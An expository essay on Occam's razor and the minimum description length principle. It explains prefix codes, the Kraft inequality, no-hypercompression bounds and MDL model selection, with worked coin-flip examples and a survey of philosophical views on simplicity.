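# Does the compressibility of data justify preferring simple models?

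## Codes, probabilities and what "simple" can mean

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler explanation is preferable to a more complicated one. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and statisticians have developed versions of the principle that measure simplicity by the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write something down. In these versions, learning from data means finding a shorter way to write the data, which is possible only if the data contain regularities.

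Peter Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts with a record of 10,000 binary digits, 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line computer program can print the record. A slightly longer program prints the same 10,000 digits and then only 1s. The two outputs first differ at digit 10,001, which nobody has seen. Nearly everyone would bet on the shorter program. Whether that bet is justified, and in what sense, depends on how one measures length and on what exactly the person betting claims.

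### Codes and code lengths

A code gives each possible record its own string of bits, a codeword, from which a receiver can recover the record exactly. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's example gives the symbols a, b and c the codewords 0, 10 and 11. A receiver who reads a 0 knows at once that it stands for a. If c had the codeword 01 instead, the string 010 could mean a followed by b or c followed by a, and the sender would need an extra mark to separate the symbols. Any code that receivers can decode without such marks can be replaced by a prefix code that is just as short.

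A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. For example, no prefix code has three codewords of lengths 1, 1 and 2, because 0 and 1 use up the one-bit strings and every longer string begins with one of them. The Kraft inequality states that a prefix code with codeword lengths L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on exists if and only if the sum of the terms 2⁻ᴸ is at most 1. Lengths 1, 2 and 2 meet this condition because ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, while lengths 1, 1 and 2 give 1¼.

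*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this with a picture. On the line from 0 to 1, the codeword 0 occupies the left half, 10 the third quarter and 11 the last quarter. Each further bit halves the interval, so a codeword of L bits occupies a length of 2⁻ᴸ. Two intervals overlap only when one codeword is the beginning of another, which never happens in a prefix code, so their total length is at most 1. Conversely, given codeword lengths that satisfy the inequality, we can cut adjacent intervals of the matching sizes from the left end, largest first, and read off the codewords.

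If a prefix code gives each record a codeword of L bits, the numbers 2⁻ᴸ sum to at most 1, so they can be treated as the records' probabilities. Any shortfall below 1 goes to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Conversely, for any probability distribution P, there is a prefix code in which each record x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. A record of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one more. An ideal code built on P omits the rounding and uses exactly −log₂ P(data) bits.

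Despite this correspondence, giving a hypothesis a short codeword does not by itself make it likely. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the correspondence to read a measure of complexity as a prior, meaning probabilities assigned before seeing the data. This is mathematically sound, but Grünwald points out that a person who encodes data with a certain code need not think that the data come from the corresponding distribution, and that the data may not come from any distribution. The code built on P is guaranteed to have the shortest expected length of any code only when the data follow P.

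### A thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets a particular sequence with 700 heads. If the coin is fair, every sequence of 1,000 flips has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the corresponding code uses 1,000 bits, the same as writing 1 for each head and 0 for each tail. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, this sequence has probability 0.7⁷⁰⁰ × 0.3³⁰⁰. The corresponding code uses −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.515 bits, for each head and about 1.737 bits for each tail, for a total of 360 + 521, or about 881 bits.

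The same arithmetic works for other coins and other records:

| Code built on | Bits for a record with 700 heads | Bits for a record with 500 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin with 0.7 chance of heads | 881 | 1,126 |
| Coin with 0.9 chance of heads | 1,103 | 1,737 |

Because of the Kraft inequality, the 0.7 code can give short descriptions to records that are mostly heads only by giving long descriptions to others, such as balanced ones. The 0.9 code is built on a bias in the right direction, but the bias is too strong, so the code needs more bits for the 700-heads record than writing each flip as one bit.

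A saving of 119 bits means that the record is roughly 2¹¹⁹ times as probable under the 0.7 coin as under the fair coin. The receiver also has to know the figure 0.7, but ten bits are enough to specify any of the 1,001 possible counts of heads, so most of the saving remains. Compression means describing data in fewer bits than a stated baseline code needs, including the bits used to state the model. If those bits weren't counted, any record could be compressed to one bit, because anyone who had already seen it could design a code that gives it the single codeword 1.

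The sender also has to encode the record as a whole rather than flip by flip. Rounding each flip's code length up to a full number of bits would use 1 bit for every head and 2 for every tail, or 1,300 bits in total. Rounding up only the total adds less than one bit.

Codes based on coin flips can exploit only an excess of heads or tails, so they would save little on the repeated 0001. In the most general approach, any computer program can count as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Switching to another universal computer changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string.

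### Three ways of being simple

Statisticians use the word "model" for both a single hypothesis and a family of hypotheses. "A coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time" is a single hypothesis, which fixes the probability of every possible record of tosses. "A coin with some constant chance of heads" is a family of hypotheses with one adjustable parameter.

A hypothesis is simple when it takes few bits to state. A parameter value of 0.7 takes fewer bits than 0.7034918, although both values specify hypotheses in the same one-parameter family. A family of hypotheses may be simple because it has few adjustable parameters, or because it has low capacity, meaning that its members together can fit only a few different patterns of data.

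A hypothesis often has some of these properties but not others. For example, the hypothesis that the coin will produce one particular patternless sequence of 1,000 results has no parameters and can fit only one record, so it is about as simple as possible by the standards for families. But stating it takes about 1,000 bits, because the sequence has to be written out in full.

The number of parameters can also be a poor measure of capacity. Grünwald describes a comparison of two laws from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Stevens's law, y = axᵇ, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), each have two parameters, with some random noise added. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67 percent of the samples, even though Fechner's had produced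 the data. Stevens's law can fit a wider range of patterns, and with only four points it could fit the noise.

Scientists often use "simple" in another sense, for a theory with few causes or few kinds of thing in it. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, call this parsimony by components and contrast it with parsimony by constraints, which is another name for low capacity. Their example of the difference is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, which has many theoretical components and makes extremely precise predictions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, postulating an extra object, the planet Neptune, let astronomers explain disturbances in the orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

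Bits are a good measure of the length of a hypothesis and, with more work, of the flexibility of a family of models. They are a poor measure of how many kinds of thing there are in the universe, and a result about code lengths does not automatically apply to that kind of simplicity.

### Where the razor comes from

The familiar wording of Ockham's razor, that one must not multiply entities beyond necessity, comes from the Irish Franciscan John Punch, who wrote it in 1639. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* finds the sentiment, but not the sentence, in the work of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English philosopher and Franciscan friar. Ockham did write that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", in the translation that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes. He allowed that reason, experience or Scripture could each give grounds for accepting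 a further kind of entity. Aristotle had already taught that nature does nothing in vain. Isaac Newton repeated Aristotle's phrase in the *Principia* and added his own reason, that "Nature is pleased with simplicity".

### Three claims

Ockham's caution is advice to people who are choosing what to assert. Newton's reason is a statement about the universe. Defences of simplicity regularly mix the two, and the mathematics of codes makes a third claim available, about data. The three are:

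- *Simplicity as method*: preferring simple models leads to better inference from limited data, whatever the world is like.
- *Simplicity as truth*: simpler hypotheses are more probable than complex ones before anyone has seen the data.
- *Compressibility as fact*: the data that we meet in nature compress far better than chance would allow.

Any one of them can hold while the others fail.

Grünwald supplies most of this example of simplicity as a method. A researcher fits polynomials to data with random noise to learn a smooth curve relating two quantities. The curve may be arbitrarily complex, and no polynomial need match it exactly. With only a few data points, the researcher still does better to fit a second-degree polynomial than one of very high degree, which would fit the noise and predict new points badly. As the data accumulate, the sensible degree rises. This does not require simple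 curves to be more likely to be true, so Grünwald calls the preference for them a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. If the noise were much larger, the measurements would hardly compress at all, but the case for the low-degree polynomial would be stronger.

Simple hypotheses can be more likely to be true even when the data don't compress. Suppose the law governing each record is drawn at random, with shorter laws more likely to be drawn, and the shortest law, "flip a fair coin", is drawn 99% of the time. Almost every record will then be patternless and incompressible. Preferring short laws works in this world, but only because they were given higher probabilities. If long laws were more likely to be drawn, the same preference would fail, so its success in the first case is no evidence for a method that has to work whatever the world is like.

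Data can be compressible even when short hypotheses are unlikely to be true. Suppose every record consists of a thousand consecutive copies of the same patternless 10,000-bit passage. Each record compresses about a thousandfold, but the law behind the records takes about 10,000 bits to state. Preferring short hypotheses makes prediction worse in this case. A forecaster with a strong bias towards short laws will treat the bits as coin flips through most of the first copy, while one who initially gave the long law the same probability as coin flipping will recognise it after a dozen bits.

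Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether simpler theories are more likely to be true. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 to give simpler equations higher prior probability, and Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, every straight line is also a polynomial of degree at most two, with an x² coefficient of zero, so "the law is a line" can never be more probable than "the law is a polynomial of degree at most two". Comparing lines with true parabolas, whose x² coefficient is not zero, avoids this problem, but the rules of probability don't rank those two, so any higher probability for lines has to come from somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* makes the parallel point about entities. The claim "a exists" is at least as probable as "a and b exist", but it doesn't follow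 that "a exists and b does not" is more probable than "a and b exist".

Richard Swinburne accepts that nothing further supports the preference for simple theories. He holds that simplicity is evidence for truth, and that this is an ultimate principle known without experience. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for that belief under any definition of simplicity. *Occam's Razor* (2016), a page of working notes with recent updates, goes further and calls the belief "flat-out contradicted by experience", but suggests that preferring simple theories may still help people reach the truth faster. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) also defends the preference as a method, explicitly without assuming that the truth is simple.

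Scientists disagree about whether data are in fact compressible, which is at least partly a matter for observation. Einstein thought that experience so far justified the belief that nature is mathematically simple. Francis Crick warned that Occam's razor is useful in physics but can be very dangerous in biology. Oreskes and other earth scientists, writing in *Science* in 1994, saw "scant empirical evidence that the world is actually simple" and traced the commitment to simplicity to seventeenth-century theology.

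## Why models that compress data are rare

Data would compress very little by chance, because every code has only a few short codewords. We need this baseline to tell whether data from nature compress better than chance would allow.

### Counting short codewords

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Suppose a prefix code shortens some of them by at least c bits, so their codewords have at most n − c bits. Each of these codewords adds at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁾ to the sum in the Kraft inequality. The sum can't exceed 1, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of these codewords. The code therefore shortens at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of all n-bit strings by c bits or more.

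So at most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by 20, whatever the length of the strings. For example, a code for three-bit strings could write 000 as 0 and each of the other seven strings as a 1 followed by the string itself. One string in eight becomes two bits shorter, which is within the limit of one in four, and the other seven become one bit longer.

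The limit applies to every code, even one that allows any computer program as a description. Each program prints only one string, and there are too few short programs for most strings to have one.

When a fair coin produces the string, all 2ⁿ strings are equally probable, so the fraction is also a probability. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) uses this to explain why any reasonable observer stops believing that a coin is fair after a thousand tails in a row. Nobody does so after an irregular sequence of a thousand flips, although a fair coin gives both sequences the same probability. The difference is that the run of tails has a short description. If the shortest program for an n-bit string has n − d bits, the string is evidence against a fair coin with a p-value of 2⁻ᵈ, where a p-value is the chance that a fair coin gives a result at least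 that extreme. Using this does not require finding the shortest program, because it can't be longer than any other program that prints the string. The evidence is therefore at least as strong as the length of any such program implies.

### Chance models other than the fair coin

The same limit holds for data from any probability distribution P. It bounds the probability that any other given prefix code, fixed before anyone sees the data, will encode the data in at least K fewer bits than the ideal code built on P.

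Let Q(x) = 2⁻ᴸ⁽ˣ⁾. By the Kraft inequality, the numbers Q(x) add up to at most 1. If the second code saves s bits on a record x, then Q(x)/P(x) = 2ˢ. When we average this ratio over the data that P produces, each record contributes P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Q(x), so the average is at most 1.

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has probability at most 2⁻ᴷ of reaching 2ᴷ or more, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. So when the data come from P, the chance that the second code beats P's own code by K bits or more is at most 2⁻ᴷ. This is the no-hypercompression inequality. Bloem and de Rooij (2018) note in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* that the chance of saving 10 bits or more is below one in a thousand, 20 bits below one in a million and 30 bits below one in a billion.

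Statisticians call a ratio like Q(x)/P(x), whose average under the hypothesis is at most 1, an e-value. It is like a gambler's winnings. Someone who stakes one coin on bets that are fair if P is true should not expect to end up with a million. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes a test of this kind by Ryabko and Monarev, who in 2005 ran the output of standard random number generators through ordinary compression programs such as zip. The programs shortened the output substantially, so the bits were not behaving like independent fair coin flips. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value. *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing* adds that any code can be used to build such a test. A badly chosen code makes the test worse at detecting real departures from chance, but the false alarm rate stays under control.

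### The 700 heads again

In the record of 1,000 flips with 700 heads, the code built on a 0.7 coin saved 119 bits. That figure can't go straight into the inequality, because the 0.7 came from counting the heads in that record. A fair test needs a code that could have been written down before the first flip. One such code uses ten bits for the number of heads, then encodes the flips with the coin code for that frequency. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) shows that stating the parameter first keeps the total within the Kraft limit.

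For 700 heads this code uses 10 + 881 = 891 bits, which is 109 fewer than the fair coin's 1,000. If the coin is fair, the chance of saving that much is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁹, or about one in 6 × 10³². The exact chance that a fair coin gives 700 or more heads is even smaller, about 2⁻¹²³, so the bound is conservative. Ten bits is also more than necessary. Grünwald and Roos describe a code that needs only about half of log₂ n extra bits when the bias is unknown, or roughly five bits for 1,000 flips.

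This caution can make the code miss evidence of bias. For a record with 550 heads, the same code takes 993 + 10 = 1,003 bits and saves nothing, even though a fair coin would land at least that far from 500 heads in fewer than two of every thousand such records. A failure to compress is therefore weak evidence that the coin is fair. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) makes the general point that a small e-value need not be evidence for a hypothesis, even though a large one is evidence against it.

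Rejecting the fair coin also doesn't rule out chance altogether, since a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads is a chance process too. Bloem and de Rooij show how to reject a whole family of chance models in one test, by comparing the length of the new code with the shortest length that any model in the family gives to the record. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, no coin with a constant bias gives a length below 881 bits. If the 700 heads all came first, a program that prints 700 heads and then 300 tails might take 50 bits. That is more than 800 bits shorter than the length any coin of constant bias gives, so the order of the flips rules out all such coins at once.

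### Short hypotheses and random labels

The same counting argument applies to hypotheses. Suppose each rule gives a definite yes or no for each of m cases, such as whether each of 50 patients will recover. In a prefix code, at most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. If a separate fair coin flip determines each correct answer, any one rule matches all m answers with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The chance that at least one of these short rules does so is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is at most 2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵐ = 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ.

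With k = 20 and m = 50, a researcher can search through as many as 1,048,576 rules and keep the best one. The chance that any of them matches 50 random answers is still at most 2⁻³⁰, less than one in a billion. The no-hypercompression inequality gives the same bound, because stating the rule takes 20 bits and the answers then take none, which saves 30 bits over writing out the 50 answers.

The bound can be extended to rules that make a few mistakes. There are 2,369,936 ways to be wrong on at most five of 50 answers, and multiplying the bound by that number gives about one chance in 450 that some 20-bit rule gets 45 or more random answers right. Longer descriptions also weaken the bound. At 40 bits, the chance of a perfect match could be as high as one in a thousand, and at 50 bits the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out, because there can be enough rules for every possible set of answers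 to have its own.

The argument uses only the fact that there are few simple rules, so it works for any equally small set of rules, simple or not. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) gives an example that numbers all possible rules in some order and allows only those whose number is m raised to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than the number of cases. With 50 cases there are 15 such rules. The third has a number more than 2,000 digits long, and the later ones have far longer numbers. The chance that any of the 15 matches 50 random answers is at most 15 × 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 75 trillion, a much stronger guarantee than the one for the million short rules.

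Anyone who draws up a small list of rules in advance can give its members short codewords, so in the theory of codes "short" means little more than "on a small list that we agreed on beforehand". Being on the list doesn't by itself make these rules simple in a sense that a scientist would recognise. One could object that they are simple because a short program can compute the number from m and then look up the rule. But according to the same page, a random list of equal size would do just as well, and nearly all the rules on a random list would be long in any ordinary language.

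### What remains after rejecting chance

Compressing models are rare, but more than one can compress the same data. *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision* (2010) comes close to saying that the data single out the model that compresses them. It proposes that scientists turn rival theories into compression programs and choose between them by how far each one shrinks the same data. In its illustrative story, a researcher called Sophie shrinks a database from 8.7 × 10¹¹ bits to 3.3 × 10⁹, which chance could not explain. Another team then reports a better compression of the same database, so Sophie's success had not singled out her theory.

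The inequality also applies to Sophie's theory. If the theory assigns a probability to every possible database, we can use it as the distribution P. If a rival code that was fixed beforehand beats P by 30 bits, we can reject the theory, just as we used the coin code to reject the fair coin. This doesn't make the rival true, because a third code may beat it. The method also fails when two hypotheses fit the data equally well and differ only in how long they take to state.

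Suppose the first thousand flips of a coin all come up heads, written as 1s. The hypotheses "always 1" and "1 until flip 1,048,576, then 0" both give this record probability 1, so the record takes no further bits once either hypothesis is stated. The second takes about 20 bits more to state, because picking out one of M numbers takes log₂ M bits and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. (If sender and receiver have not agreed on a largest number, Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers takes 41 bits.) If "always 1" takes 30 bits, the two hypotheses save 970 and 950 bits compared with writing out the flips, and either saving is more than enough to reject the fair coin.

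Neither hypothesis can be used to reject the other. To reject the one with the switch, we would need a code that describes the thousand 1s in fewer bits than the code based on that hypothesis, which already uses zero. The extra 20 bits are needed to state the hypothesis, and the no-hypercompression inequality doesn't count the bits used to describe a chance model. The flips don't change how probable the two hypotheses are relative to each other.

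Counting hypotheses doesn't support "always 1" either. It is a single hypothesis, while more than a million others switch to 0 at some point between the thousandth flip and flip 1,048,576. Someone who gave all these hypotheses the same probability would be almost certain that 0s will appear.

To rank them, we need another premise, about how probable each hypothesis is before the data arrive. The usual choice is to halve the probability for every extra bit of description. In Arbital's dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, each of the 32 possible five-bit programs gets probability 1/32. "Always 1" is then about a million times as probable as the hypothesis with the switch at flip 1,048,576, both before and after the thousand heads. But this premise is a version of simplicity as truth, and it does not follow from the count of short codewords. *Ockham Random* calls the argument circular when Bayesians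 use it to explain why simple theories deserve more belief, since anyone who starts with a bias towards complexity gets the opposite result.

Searches for patterns in networks run into a related problem. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair in a network of 1,000 people is linked, and the network contains a clique of 20, a group whose members are all linked to one another. Bloem and de Rooij's method names the members first and then leaves out the links between them. This saves 190 bits, one for each link, but stating the group's size and members takes about 148. With a net saving of 42 bits, the method rejects the coin-flip model at odds of about four trillion to one.

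That doesn't show that the clique means anything. Each of the twenty groups of 19 people inside it also saves about 29 bits, but these aren't twenty separate discoveries. The code might also be shorter for an unrelated reason, such as using fewer bits for the links elsewhere in the network. To guard against this, Bloem and de Rooij use the chance model's code for everything outside the pattern. In *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017), they say that a successful test has not "found evidence" for the pattern in any sense, and they use the test as a guide to patterns worth a closer look.

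### Why the code has to come first

The no-hypercompression inequality doesn't apply to a code that somebody designed after seeing the data. The proof requires the numbers Q(x) to come from a single code, so their sum, and therefore the average of the ratio, is at most 1. If the code changes with the record, each record can have a Q(x) of nearly 1. For 1,000 fair flips the sum could then be close to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the proof fails. The hypothesis "someone rigged the coin to produce exactly this sequence" is also chosen after seeing the data, so it can fit any record perfectly and always fits better than the fair coin.

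But researchers don't have to predict the pattern. In the network, nobody knew in advance which 20 people would form the clique. The code had a description for every possible clique from the start, and the 148 bits that state the clique's size and members account for the search through all the cliques. Bloem and de Rooij conclude that researchers can examine as many cliques as they like and report the best, with no further correction for the number of attempts. Researchers do need a correction if they try several chance models on the same data.

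Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, ask when a description that someone thinks of only after the event can count as evidence against chance. They discuss Nicholas Caputo, a county clerk in New Jersey and a Democrat, whose drawings gave the Democrats the top line on the ballot 40 times out of 41. With fair drawings, the chance of 40 or more is about one in 50 billion. Every particular sequence of 41 results is improbable, but they argue that "all but one" is so brief a description that someone could easily have written it down beforehand. Similarly, if the wife of a lottery's president wins the main prize, few people will accept the excuse that somebody had to win.

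*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* measures how heavily an event counts against chance by multiplying its probability by 2 for every bit in its shortest description, with smaller results counting more heavily. An event with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and a 1,000-bit description comes out at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it counts more heavily against chance than one with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a 100-bit description, which comes out at 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. The weakness of this method is that someone who chooses the description language after seeing the data can give almost any event a short description.

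Even the length of the record can be chosen after looking at the data. A researcher who checks the saving after every flip and stops when it is large has many chances to be fooled. Some codes protect against this. Laplace's rule of succession predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t flips, and the code built on it doesn't depend on when the flipping will stop. It encodes the record with 700 heads in about 886 bits. If the coin is fair, the chance that this code ever saves K bits or more, however long the flipping goes on, is at most 2⁻ᴷ. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that codes built on a single probability distribution over the whole sequence give this protection in general. Codes tailored to one sample size can lose it, even when they compress a sample of that size extremely well.

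## Choosing a model by minimum description length

A researcher who has rejected chance may still have several models that compress the data. In 1978, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed minimum description length (MDL), a rule for choosing among them. For each model, the researcher adds the bits needed to state the model to the bits needed to encode the data using the model, then picks the model with the smallest total.

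After a thousand heads, each recorded as 1, the hypotheses "always 1" and "1 until flip 1,048,576, then 0" fit the data equally well. Minimum description length (MDL) selects "always 1" because the other hypothesis takes about 20 more bits to state. The flips don't support this choice, which results from counting the bits needed to state the hypothesis. MDL's defenders have to show that counting them is a good policy.

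### Rissanen's two-part code

In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a hypothesis H, then the data D encoded with the ideal code based on H. The total length is L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H). For a curve fitted to noisy points, the first part encodes the curve's coefficients and the second encodes how far each point lies from the curve. A higher-degree curve lengthens the first part and usually shortens the second. The shortest total tends to come from a fairly simple curve that fits well but not perfectly.

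A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, so the sender has to round it. Suppose 1,000 flips give exactly 500 heads, and the sender and receiver have agreed on a list of equally spaced biases. The table shows the bits required when 0.5 falls midway between two biases on the list, the worst position for this record.

| Biases on the list | Bits to name one | Extra bits for the flips | Total extra bits |
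|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Five bits is the best length for stating the bias, and half of log₂ 1,000 is 4.98. By chance, the frequency of heads in 1,000 flips typically differs from the coin's true bias by about 0.016, so a sender who states the bias much more finely than that uses bits to describe chance variation. Misstating the bias wastes bits in proportion to the number of flips and to the square of the error. With four times as many flips, the sender should therefore halve the spacing between the listed values, which takes one more bit. This gives about half of log₂ n bits for each parameter, where n is the number of flips. The listed values also need to be closer together near 0 and 1, where the same error wastes more bits.

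L(D | H) is straightforward to compute once we have H, but L(H) depends on how we choose to encode hypotheses. Grünwald explains that almost any fixed code for hypotheses works in the long run. If the data came from one of the hypotheses and that hypothesis has a codeword, MDL will pick it given enough data, for many kinds of hypothesis family.

However, the code must not change with the sample size. Otherwise, the list for n flips could consist entirely of rules that look back over n − 1 flips and then predict the last one with certainty, all with codewords of the same length. Whatever the record, one of these rules would fit it perfectly, so the researcher would overfit no matter how much data came in. Even among codes that stay fixed, different ones can favour different hypotheses when the sample is small, which is why critics call the method arbitrary.

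### One code for a whole family

Two-part codes also waste codewords. A sender could describe a record with 700 heads using a bias of 0.70 or 0.68, and the code reserves a codeword for each description, although the sender only uses the shorter one. The Kraft inequality limits how many short codewords a code can have, so removing the unused codewords would allow others to be shorter.

From the 1980s, Rissanen worked on codes that encode data using a whole family of hypotheses, without specifying any one member. A universal code for a family encodes every possible data sequence in nearly as few bits as the member that fits that sequence best. The code is universal only relative to its family, so a universal code for coins may be useless for other patterns.

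In Grünwald's example, the family consists of nine coins, with biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The sender can't use the best coin's code for each record, because the receiver wouldn't know which coin that was. No single code can match the best coin on every record, because it would have to give each record at least the probability that its best coin gives it, and those probabilities add up to more than 1.

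First specifying one of the nine coins takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits, however long the record is. The regret is the number of extra bits a code uses compared with the best member of the family, chosen with hindsight. Averaging the nine coins' probabilities with fixed weights, as Bayesians do, also gives a universal code.

The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code makes the worst possible regret as small as it can be. For each record, we take the probability that its best-fitting hypothesis gives it. These numbers add up to more than 1, so we divide each by their sum:

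P_NML(x) = P(x | best hypothesis for x) ÷ Σ P(y | best hypothesis for y), where the sum runs over all possible records y.

In the family of all coins, the best coin for a record of two heads always lands heads and gives that record probability 1. For one head and one tail in a given order, the best coin is fair and gives that record probability ¼.

| Record | Probability under its best coin | NML probability | NML bits | Fair coin bits |
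|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 2 |
| Heads, tails | ¼ | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2 |
| Tails, heads | ¼ | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 2 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1 | | |

The regret is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, for all four records. The NML probabilities add up to 1, and no code's probabilities can add up to more, so any other code must give at least one record a lower probability than NML does. Its regret on that record is higher than 1.32 bits. The Soviet information theorist Yuri Shtarkov published the NML code in 1987, and Rissanen adopted it for MDL in 1996.

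The logarithm of the sum, here log₂ 2.5, is the family's parametric complexity. It measures how much of the space of possible records the family can fit well. A family with a single hypothesis has a sum of 1 and a complexity of zero. If a family can fit every string of n bits perfectly, the sum is 2ⁿ and the complexity is n bits, so the code takes n bits for every record and compresses nothing.

The complexity of a finite family is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in it, and it is lower if the data may not be enough to tell some of them apart. For the family of all coins and 1,000 flips, the sum is 40.3, so the complexity is about 5.3 bits, and the flips can in effect distinguish about 40 coins.

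### 530 heads in 1,000 flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 530 times in 1,000 flips. A bias of 0.53 fits best, and its code takes 997.4 bits, 2.6 fewer than the fair coin's 1,000. But the sender would have to know the bias in advance to use that code. Adding 5.3 bits for the flexibility of the family of possible biases gives 1,002.7 bits, so minimum description length selects the fair coin.

| Heads in 1,000 flips | Best-fitting coin | With 5.3 bits for flexibility | Fair coin |
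|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 997.4 | 1,002.7 | 1,000 |
| 550 | 992.8 | 998.1 | 1,000 |
| 700 | 881.3 | 886.6 | 1,000 |

The family of all coins starts to give a shorter code than the fair coin at 543 heads. With 550 heads it saves about two bits, whereas the cruder code that used ten bits to state the number of heads saved nothing.

MDL prefers the fair coin only weakly when there are 530 heads. The 2.7-bit difference means the fair coin gives the record between six and seven times the probability that the NML code does. The coin could well have a bias of 0.53. MDL only implies that 1,000 flips are too few to make estimating the bias worthwhile. If the same frequency held up over 10,000 flips, the best-fitting coin would save 26 bits while the penalty for flexibility would rise only to about 7, so the fair coin's code would be 19 bits longer than the NML code.

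### Families with the same number of parameters

We can rarely add up the probabilities of all possible records directly. For large samples and well-behaved families with k parameters, Rissanen derived an approximation:

parametric complexity ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters, n for the sample size and I(θ) for the Fisher information, which measures how easily data can distinguish a parameter value from nearby values. With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix, and its determinant, det I(θ), combines the entries into a single number.

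For a coin, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with a bias of 0.99, since a small change in bias is much easier to detect when tails are rare. The integral is π, so the formula gives 3.66 + 1.65 = 5.31 bits for 1,000 flips, close to the exact 5.33. Grünwald's calculation for the coin mistakenly uses θ(1 − θ) instead of its reciprocal and would give about 2.3 bits. With that figure, the family of all coins would narrowly beat the fair coin at 530 heads.

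The first term of the formula depends only on the number of parameters and the sample size. The integral depends on the parameters' range and how they affect the distribution, so two families with equal numbers of parameters can have very different complexities. For example, the family of coins with biases between 0.45 and 0.55 has one parameter, like the family of all coins, but its complexity for 1,000 flips is only about 1.8 bits. A researcher who chose this narrower family before the flips would need 999.2 bits for the record with 530 heads, slightly fewer than the 1,000 bits required with the fair coin.

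Stevens's law and Fechner's law, both from psychophysics, have two parameters each. The integral is larger for Stevens's law, so MDL favours Fechner's law when both fit a set of measurements equally well.

The complexity is infinite for some common families, such as normal distributions (bell curves) whose mean could be any number. Statisticians can deal with this by first encoding a range that contains the average of the data, then using the NML code for that range. The code length then depends slightly on where the data lie.

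Grünwald warns that the approximation can be badly wrong when the number of parameters isn't small compared with the sample size. He attributes some of MDL's poor practical results to researchers using the formula on samples that were too small.

### Predicting each item from those before it

Any probability distribution over whole records also gives a prediction for each item based on the items before it. The probability of a record is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The code length is therefore the sum of −log₂ of each item's probability given the items before it.

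Prequential coding (from "predictive" and "sequential") builds a code this way from the start. The forecaster estimates the parameters from the items so far, predicts the next one, and then updates the estimate. For coin flips, the estimate shouldn't be the raw frequency of heads. After two tails, the forecaster would give heads a probability of zero, and if the third flip came up heads, its code length would be infinite.

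After h heads in t flips, a better estimate of the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + ½)/(t + 1), which is like starting with half a head and half a tail already on record. If the flips are heads, heads, tails, this estimate gives the actual results probabilities of ½, ¾ and ⅙. Encoding them then takes 1 + 0.42 + 2.58 = 4 bits, compared with 3 bits if every flip is given a probability of ½.

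Over 1,000 flips with 530 heads, this estimate gives a total of 1,002.7 bits, the same as the NML code to one decimal place. The 5.3 bits can therefore also be interpreted as the extra bits caused by bad predictions made while still learning the bias. A bias of 0.53 saves only 2.6 bits on this record compared with a fair coin, so after 1,000 flips the forecaster's code is still longer than the fair coin's 1,000 bits.

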